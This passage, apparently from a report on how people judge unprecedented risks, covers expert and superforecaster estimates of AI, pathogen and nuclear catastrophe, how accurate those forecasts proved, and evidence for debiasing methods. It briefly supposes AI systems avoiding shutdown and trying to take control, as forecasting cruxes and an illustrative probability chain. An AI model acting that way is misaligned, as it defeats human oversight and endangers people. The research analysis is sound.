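| Who decided | Scientists, then the NIH | Flu researchers, then the US government | The US government, for its own funding only |
| What they left out | Weapons, ethics and the public | At first, whether to do the experiments | Any estimate of the probability |
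| Evidence that mattered most | Tests on weakened bacteria | None that settled the risk | Studies of single mirror molecules |
| Main cost | Months of delay, or years for some work | Lost or delayed research on viruses | Very little so far |

Berg's group avoided normalcy bias, since they acted on a danger that had never harmed anyone. They overestimated the danger, and later tests corrected their estimates. But almost everyone at the meeting was a molecular biologist, and they paid most attention to the kind of failure they knew, laboratory accidents, and hardly any to deliberate harm.

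American policy on gain-of-function research has followed events in the news, as one would expect from the availability heuristic. The 2014 pause came after lapses with anthrax and smallpox, and the ban came after a pandemic of disputed origin. But the lapses were also evidence that good laboratories make mistakes, so the officials who reacted to them were not simply biased. Hiring outside analysts was a sensible check on researchers who had been judging their own work, although the NIH, which funded the research, also paid for the assessment.

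The mirror-life group came closest to overcoming motivated reasoning. Scientists who would like to build something have a motive to conclude that it is safe, so their warning is stronger evidence than the same warning from a lifelong opponent. One Stanford author signed the article despite worrying that it would add to fear of biotechnology (Stanford University, 2024).

Their agreement is weaker evidence than 38 signatures might suggest, because they all worked from one shared analysis. If it contains a mistake, they probably all made it. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of the Washington meeting, acknowledges that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund paid for the event and helped to form its scope. The speakers may have been entirely independent, but a sponsor that helps to choose the questions can influence which doubts come up. An immunologist who thinks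 the danger is exaggerated, and who has her own funding to test that view on single molecules, would be a better check than another signatory.

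## How well can experts forecast dangers that have no precedent?

The biologists who warned about mirror life gave no probability of a catastrophe, but thousands of people have given one for AI. Their estimates differ widely, and researchers have spent several years testing how good such forecasts are and studying why forecasters disagree.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make their forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

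The Brier score also rewards people for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives one event a 90% chance and another 20%, and only the first happens. Her score is (0.1² + 0.2²)/2, or 0.025. A colleague who said 60% and 40% scores 0.16. A perfect score is 0, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%. If both events had happened, she would have scored 0.325 and her cautious colleague 0.26, because the Brier score punishes confident mistakes heavily. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, average about 0.081 on one set of questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

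Neither measure helps much in judging forecasts of extinction. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% will score 0.00001, which is almost the same.

A good record on short-term questions is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting unprecedented dangers. People who forecast elections or prices usually have many past cases to learn from, and they find out within months whether they were right. Even on these ordinary questions, it takes hundreds of cases to check whether very small probabilities are accurate.

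### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war or other dangers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts to supply the knowledge, the superforecasters to supply the forecasting skill, and the two groups to settle on good estimates together.

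Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and revised their answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and revision. In a fourth stage, participants read another team's arguments and could change their forecasts once more.

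The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. They couldn't do this for extinction, so on distant questions they paid participants for predicting what the others would say. They also rewarded explanations that improved other people's forecasts. A participant could therefore do well on the distant questions by knowing what others believed, even if those beliefs were wrong.

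The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, and a catastrophe as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The institute's full report gives these medians for the period to 2100.

| Cause | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.1% |
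| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 8% | 4% |

The experts gave higher estimates throughout, and the gap was widest for the events with the least precedent. The medians differed by a factor of two for a nuclear catastrophe, seven for extinction through nuclear war, and 100 for extinction through an engineered pathogen. People know something about what bombs and epidemics do to cities and countries, but almost nothing about what would kill the last few thousand survivors.

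*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion, even though participants had a reason to share their best arguments.

### Looking for the root of the disagreement

The institute then ran a smaller study with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

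The two groups worked together to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could acquire resources, adapt to new obstacles and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Even the most informative questions would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved in 2030.

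The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many sceptics thus took the danger seriously but expected it to develop slowly.

### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with what happened. AI improved faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems achieved.

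| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four mistakes are related, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have made all of them. The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underrate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology.

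Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual could not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, and such rules predict both well. A rule that assumes no change would also be right about human extinction every time until an extinction occurred.

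The institute found that correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore gave policymakers no reason to prefer either the more worried forecasters or the less worried ones.

Some forecasts of AI progress have continued to be too low. The institute now surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters every month. In late 2025, the median expert on this panel expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

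A reader's comment on that page gives a reason for caution about this example. The set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had together already solved three. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate between about 12% and 62%.

Another question had a similar result. The research group METR times human experts on software tasks and finds the longest tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time. When the institute asked about this in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

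Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a public survey about that year. According to the summary in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. People who choose to answer such a survey probably follow AI closely, so the panel's low forecasts may partly reflect who sits on it.

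Events seem to have changed forecasters' views more than debate did. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity counts as 8 and agriculture as 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. But the scale measures the size of AI's effects, good or bad, so forecasters who agree on it may still disagree about the danger.

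### Current estimates

AI Impacts, the research group whose question wording Thomas Dietterich criticised, published its fourth survey of AI researchers in September 2026. The researchers had answered in December 2024, so their answers don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. The institute collected its panel's latest forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive more recently, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and reported them in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

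| Question | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Year when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | Panel experts, 2026 | 2050 |
| The same | Panel superforecasters, 2026 | 2047 |
| Year by which machines are as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Year by which it is as likely as not that every occupation could be automated | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |
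| Chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% |

The researchers' forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or loss of power doubled from 5% to 10% between the last two rounds. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, gives the average as 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* puts the middle half of the answers between 1% and 25%. Researchers also disagreed about which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

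Some current and former employees of AI companies give much higher numbers, but these are hard to compare because their time frames and conditions differ. In examples from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate could be far lower if he expects regulation. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% and gives no date.

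### Who answers, and what they think the question means

Different groups can give very different answers to nearly the same question. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe loss of power, while the audience at the Harvard talk mentioned in section 3 gave about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The tournament also had a selection problem. Its call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on a forum where many people already worried about existential risk, and applicants were asked for their views on the subject.

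AI Impacts avoided this by inviting everyone who had recently published at six leading venues, but only 10% replied. Of those who answered the questions on extreme outcomes, 51% gave them at least a 10% chance. Depending on how the other 90% of invited researchers would have answered, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%, though neither end of that range is likely. A comment on the previous round, posted under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suggests that unworried researchers may not have bothered to open the survey. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the method.

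The wording of the question has a large effect on forecasts, even within one sample. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, because jobs consist of tasks. Yet the researchers' dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for jobs, and the survey team doesn't know why they differ. Anyone who quotes only one of these dates is therefore also choosing how soon full automation seems likely.

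Some other disagreements come from different definitions. In an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that AGI already exists, meaning a system that matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. The institute's panel uses a stricter definition, under which AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

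The definition of "catastrophe" is just as flexible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, specialists judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

The public's answers in section 3 suggest that anchoring may also distort the experts' extinction estimates. People who answer in percentages tend to choose round numbers such as 1, 5 or 10. The rise in the researchers' median from 5% to 10% may therefore exaggerate how much their opinions changed.

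### Bias, reference classes or world models?

Karger and colleagues think bias explains part of the disagreement. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result could soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. However, AI's progress surprised the sceptics more, which is what normalcy bias would produce. Both sides are probably biased, and the tournament did not show whose estimate of the risk of extinction is less accurate.

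Forecasters may also start from different reference classes, the sets of past cases they treat as similar. Someone who compares AI with electricity, cars and computers will start with a very low probability of extinction, because no invention has yet wiped out humanity. The starting probability will be higher for someone who compares AI with the arrival of a more capable species, since several kinds of human lived 100,000 years ago and only one is left. Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) describes the dispute in the institute's smaller study as partly about the burden of proof, meaning which side has to overturn the other's starting point.

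The choice of comparison for AI can't be the whole explanation, because the tournament's largest gap concerned extinction through engineered pathogens. The two groups seem to differ more generally, because superforecasters often start from how rarely something has happened, while specialists spend their careers studying how it could happen.

The remaining explanation is that people have different world models, or beliefs about how one event leads to another. Suppose a catastrophe requires AGI by 2100, then an AI that tries to take control, then a failure to stop it. On the institute's panel, both the median expert and the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. The other figures in this example are invented.

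| | AGI by 2100 | It tries to take control | People fail to stop it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 80% | 5% | 3% | 0.12% |

Two disagreements, by factors of 10 and about 17, are enough to produce the whole gap between the groups in the smaller study, and neither would have to come from a mistake in reasoning. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers about one such link, whether AI systems that build better AI systems would set off explosive growth in ability. The researchers disagreed about whether this could happen, when it might happen and how dangerous it would be.

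Differences in world models and starting points fit the evidence better than bias alone. They explain why months of argument changed so little, and why the two groups could be far apart about 2100 yet close about the next thousand years. Correcting people's biases, even perfectly, would therefore probably leave much of the gap. Individual forecasters are also unsure of their own models. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

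### Using forecasts that differ by a factor of 100

Policymakers can use the points on which the groups agree. In the tournament, both experts and superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear war and engineered pathogens as a cause of extinction. They disagreed about a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, for which the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first and the experts ranked AI first. A government dividing a safety budget can learn something from these rankings without trusting the percentages.

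A group's median forecast is also a better guide than the forecast of its most confident member. In the tournament, the median short-term forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But taking the median can't remove an error the whole group shares, and the tournament's forecasters shared one about AI's progress.

Policymakers can also act without deciding which group is right, by taking a weighted average of the two estimates. Giving the concerned group's 20% a weight of 10%, and the sceptics' 0.12% a weight of 90%, produces a risk of 2.1%. In section 2's invented example, waiting would be the best choice for anyone who gave the concerned group a weight between about 1% and 15%. But the highest estimates have the most influence on an average, so policymakers need a reason for the weight they give each estimate and can't simply include every alarming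 number.

Some measures make sense across most of the range. A commenter on Hanania's article argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, reducing the risk by orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to fund safety research in either case, but it doesn't settle whether to stop, because in the invented example society should wait at 2% and stop at 17%.

Conditional forecasts may be more useful than another estimate of the total risk. In a small pilot for METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress, and what would happen to society, if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical results. A minister who knows what each group would expect to follow a particular test result can plan for that result now, and will learn within a few years whether it has happened.

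## Which methods of correcting bias have been shown to work?

Different world models may explain most of the gap between forecasters, but people also make errors that better methods could remove. A debiasing method is training or a procedure meant to reduce cognitive bias. Psychologists usually test one by checking whether people make a particular mistake less often soon after using it. For decisions about dangerous technologies, the improvement also has to last, carry over to unfamiliar problems and make judgements more accurate. A method that only lowered everyone's confidence, for example, would help overconfident people but make everyone else's judgement worse.

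### Warning people about a bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Courts and official inquiries are prone to it because they judge safety decisions after an accident. Yudkowsky points out that to prevent the Challenger disaster, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the damaged O-rings did at the time.

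Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, in case debris caught under it and dammed the river. The watchman would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring him made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the students who considered the decision in advance, 24% wanted to hire him. Others heard the same evidence in a mock trial after a flood, and 57.7% of them found the city negligent. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. This made almost no difference, and 56.0% found the city negligent.

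With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of 20 percentage points. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the students may not have followed the instruction, since the methods that reduced hindsight bias in earlier studies made people write down their reasons. They also consider whether the students who judged in advance were wrong, because people may underestimate the likelihood of events that have not happened yet. But the river had reached dangerous levels in only 5 of the previous 60 years, and a flood also required something to block the bridge, so it was reasonable to put the yearly chance of a flood below 10%.

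Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more hopeful about instructions that jurors hear before the evidence. JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight* reports that people who heard such an instruction gave significantly lower estimates of the chance of injury than people who did not. Timing alone can't explain the different results, because the judge in the drawbridge trial also gave part of the warning before the evidence. Lower estimates also may not change many verdicts. If courts cannot correct for hindsight bias, companies that expect harsh verdicts have an incentive to spend more on precautions than the risk justifies.

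Warnings do little against anchoring either. In 1996 Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported that people found it hard to resist an anchor even after being warned about it. People don't notice how far the anchor has moved their estimate, so they don't know how much to correct it. Paying people for accurate answers did not reduce the effect in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment.

### Paying for the right answer and talking it over

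Paying people for correct answers and letting them discuss the question help reduce the conjunction fallacy. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) put the question about Linda to 361 students. Some worked alone, and others could talk to one or two people before giving their own answers. The table shows how many got it wrong.

| | No reward for accuracy | $4 for the right answer |
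|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58.1% | 33.0% |
| In pairs | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| In threes | 25.6% | 10.4% |

With paid and unpaid students combined, the error rate was 45.0% for students working alone, 34.0% for pairs and 17.2% for groups of three. These combined rates are less reliable than the figures in the table because the share of paid students differed between the three group sizes.

If each student erred independently with probability p, and anyone who saw the right answer could convince the others, a group of n would be wrong with probability pⁿ. That is 34% for unpaid pairs and 20% for unpaid groups of three. The actual groups were wrong more often, so some students who would have been right alone probably failed to persuade their partners or gave way to them.

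The effect of money is also uncertain because the students who could win $4 learned that there was a correct answer, which may have made them look for a catch. *Debating the conjunction fallacy* (Collins) describes another test, in which 60 people chose which statement about Linda they would rather bet $10 on, and 56% still made the error.

Discussion works well on this question because most people accept the solution once someone explains it. Nobody can prove the right probability of an AI catastrophe that way, and four months of argument in the 2022 tournament changed few minds. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) notes that incentives can also do harm, because people who don't know how they are biased may respond to a reward by trying harder with the wrong method.

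### Training that lasts

Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single training session could have a lasting effect. Participants watched a video for about 30 minutes or played a computer game for about an hour. Both covered three biases and how to counter them. Players of the game also faced situations that tend to produce those biases, got feedback on how biased their choices had been, and had a chance to practise.

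One experiment covered confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes), attributing people's behaviour to their character when circumstances caused it, and believing oneself less biased than others. Another covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming other people think as one does. The table gives the smallest reduction in bias that each kind of training produced.

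| | Immediately | At least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 32% | 24% |
| Video | 19% | 19% |

Participants also improved on types of problems that the training had not covered. But they were answering test questions, which may have reminded them of what they had learned.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested business students in Paris while hiding from them the connection between the test and a debiasing training game. The test was a class exercise modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, in which a racing team had to choose whether to race on a cold day. A graph of past engine failures showed no clear link with temperature. Only students who compared it with a graph of races without failures could see that the engine was almost certain to fail. Among the 108 students who had not yet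 played the training game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had.

The article's abstract reports that trained students were 29% less likely to choose badly, but the reduction calculated from these percentages is about 19%. Training changed the decision of roughly one student in seven, and most trained students still chose badly.

The students chose their own training dates, so the better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. The trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the game might have caused that. Sellier and colleagues therefore also compared students who played in the three days before the exercise with those who played in the three days after it. These two groups were probably more alike, and the gap between them was wider, at 48.0% against 72.7%.

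It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Of the 57 students who had played the game six or seven weeks before the exercise, 63.2% chose to race. That is 9 percentage points lower than among untrained students, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* also cautions that this was a single field experiment and that researchers need to repeat it in other areas. The exercise was realistic, but no engines or lives were at stake.

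In a 2021 review, Hans Korteling, Jasmin Gerritsma and Alexander Toet found only 12 suitable studies that measured the effects of debiasing at least two weeks later. Only one tested whether the benefit carried over to a different setting. Training with games usually still reduced bias after the delay, and did so more than videos, but the reviewers found too little evidence that such training would substantially improve real-life decisions. Skill in one field often doesn't carry over to another. For example, Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge.

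The evidence for training forecasters is better, because researchers can compare their predictions with events. In the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that began in 2011, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to a training session in probability that took less than an hour. The volunteers learned to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. In each of four years, the trained group's Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the untrained group's. If an event happens, a forecast of about 62% scores 10% better than a forecast of 60%.

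### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Considering the opposite means making a judgement, writing down a few reasons why it could be wrong, and then revising it. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tried a version of this on supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Each group read one study that supported its view and one that contradicted it. People usually find fault with the unwelcome study and become more convinced of their own view. Asking participants to be fair and unbiased did not prevent this. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

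The method also weakens anchoring. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked German car experts to value a used car after mentioning either a high or a low price. When the experts first gave reasons why that price might be wrong, its effect on their valuations fell by about two-thirds.

People who try to reduce hindsight bias by thinking of reasons an event could have turned out differently should look for only a few. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people to list either two or ten ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias, apparently because the difficulty of finding that many convinced them that no other outcome had been likely.

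People can also use the method to average their own guesses. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, describes an experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig in which people answered factual questions, considered how they might be wrong, and then answered again. Averaging the two answers improved accuracy modestly, by about 4%, compared with 0.3% when people answered twice without that step.

A premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised, applies the same idea to a group's plan. Before the group commits to it, the leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have heard them all, and the group revises the plan. An engineer who would hesitate to criticise her manager's project can voice her doubts, because everyone has to explain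 the failure.

In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington studied the explanations people gave for events, but did not check whether those explanations were right. Their experiment therefore does not support the claim, often made by advocates who cite it, that imagining a failure makes people 30% better at identifying what could cause it. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem lowered students' confidence in a university's plan for a flu epidemic more than listing pros and cons did. Nobody tested the plan, so the lower confidence may or may not have been more accurate.

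A red team is a group whose job is to find the flaws in a plan or system. In computer security, its success is easy to check because the team either breaks in or fails to. For plans, the closest evidence comes from experiments in which someone plays devil's advocate. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review found that this led to better decisions than relying on one expert's recommendation. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one playing devil's advocate, so it is probably best to include real sceptics in a red team. Even when a good red team finds no flaws, there may still be one. If the chance of a serious flaw was 50% before the test, and the team would find such a flaw 80% of the time, finding none lowers the chance to about 17%.

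### Combining experts' estimates

Members of a group should write down their estimates before they talk, because discussion can make their errors more alike. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the error of the average of n estimates has a standard deviation of

σ√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

With ten experts and a σ of 20, the standard deviation of the error in their average estimate is 6.3 if their errors are independent but 14.8 if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.5. At that correlation, it would stay above 14 even with a thousand experts.

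In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions and let some of them see other people's guesses. Those students' guesses moved closer together, but their average did not become more accurate. Discussion can still help people share information, so in the Delphi method experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, read one another's, and then revise their estimates.

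People also often ask the best-known expert for a range. Yudkowsky thinks this invites anchoring and overconfidence, and says that the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* obtained estimates this way. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, developed a method that first tests the experts.

Analysts begin with "seed questions", to which they know the answers and the experts do not. For each one, an expert gives three numbers, which she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true value. Her calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get results at least as poor as hers. On ten questions, for example, about one true value should fall outside her 5% to 95% range. If five do, she is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would miss that many only about 0.2% of the time. The analysts multiply her calibration score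 by a score for how narrow her ranges are, and the result determines her weight. Experts below a minimum level of calibration get no weight. The analysts then use the weights to combine the experts' answers to the question they care about.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and checking the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26. Cooke was testing his own method, so an independent check would be stronger evidence. The method also needs seed questions that resemble the real question. Experts can be given such questions about the strength of a dam, but hardly about human extinction.

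### Starting from how similar projects turned out

Planners tend to estimate costs by imagining how the work will go, and they leave out problems they have not thought of. In reference class forecasting, they instead choose a group of similar finished projects, find out how far each one exceeded its budget, and assume that the new project will follow the same pattern unless there is good evidence that it differs. They then set the budget according to how large a risk of exceeding it they can accept.

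Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected the records this requires. His book with Dan Gardner, *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), gives the following inflation-adjusted figures.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Share of projects at least 50% over budget | Average overrun of those projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | 48% | 427% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
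| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

A government that estimates a nuclear plant will cost $10 billion should therefore expect to pay about $22 billion on average. But the figures imply that the better 45% of plants went only about 17% over budget, so the government is roughly as likely to pay around $12 billion as around $30 billion. Some planners are too optimistic, and others may understate costs to win approval. The same correction helps in both cases, provided that planners have to use it.

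In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested reference class forecasting on 24 real projects and found that it predicted costs and completion times better than the methods they compared it with. Its estimates can still be far too low. In 2004 consultants used it for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh and raised the estimate from £320 million to £400 million, which they thought had an 80% chance of being enough. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million. Part of the difference came from inflation and the city's later changes to its plans, so the case is not a clean test of the method.

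The method works best for questions with many finished cases, such as how much a reactor will cost. It works less well for reactor meltdowns, because there have been only four, and for the arrival of advanced AI, because people disagree about which past events resemble it.

### Presenting the facts differently

Changing how information is presented is sometimes easier than changing how people think. Over 100 miles, replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 1.25 gallons, while going from 34 to 50 saves 0.9. Most people would guess that the second change saves more. Morewedge and colleagues cite research showing that people make this comparison better when they see fuel use in gallons per 100 miles.

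Davies and Roy-Stang cite an experiment in which graphs of probabilities made people less likely to neglect how common something is in general. In another, people judged probabilities better after drawing samples themselves and learning what could cause a false alarm. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest similar tools for AI scenarios, as well as giving each policymaker the same options in a different random order, so that the group as a whole does not favour an option because it was listed first. These remedies require few resources, but each addresses only one kind of error, and even a clear graph of a risk can't be more accurate than the estimate behind it.

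### Which methods have faced real outcomes?

| Method | Strongest evidence | Tested against real outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Training in probability | Four years of randomised trials | Yes, on world events, mostly within a year |
| Performance weights | 33 studies with seed questions | Yes, but only on the seed questions |
| Reference class forecasting | 24 projects | Yes, on costs and completion times |
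| Independent estimates | Laboratory experiments | Only on facts that researchers could look up |
| Considering the opposite | Laboratory experiments | Only on facts that researchers could look up |
| Debiasing games | Tests two months later and one class exercise | No |
| Premortems | Small experiments on reasons and confidence | No |
| Warnings | Mixed results in mock trials | No |

The methods are ordered by the strength of the evidence for them, which may not match the size of their benefit. A premortem takes an hour and might expose a fatal flaw, so it can be worth doing even though nobody has shown that it improves results. In section 2's invented example, an hour's delay would do almost no harm compared with a possible loss of 10,000. A method that delayed a useful technology by years would need much better evidence.

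### AI systems as aids to judgement

AI systems could make some of these methods easier to use, for example by supplying counter-arguments. Hills tried this by asking ChatGPT-4o a question and then adding, "Could you be wrong?" In one test, he asked about the claim that having too many options makes people choose badly or not at all. The first answer described the effect as if it were well established. The answer to the follow-up question included doubts about the evidence, which include a review of 50 experiments that found an average effect of almost zero.

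Hills repeated each test more than ten times with similar results, but he did not measure accuracy or check what happened when the first answer was right. If every answer comes with a statement that it could be wrong, the statement doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Only the reasons given can help with that, and someone still has to check them.

Telling a model to avoid bias can make its answers less accurate. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on questions with and without something that might bias them, such as an irrelevant number. Debiasing instructions greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose the first option in a list, improving the score for this bias by 40.5%. But the instructions lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgement problems such as anchoring. Newer models may respond differently, so anyone who relies on such an instruction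 should test it on the model and type of question involved.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help people predict real events. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. Forecasts made with an advanced assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than those made with a weaker one. But the benefit was about as large when the researchers instructed the advanced assistant to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen, so the improvement probably did not come from removing bias. Six questions are also too few to show how widely the result applies.

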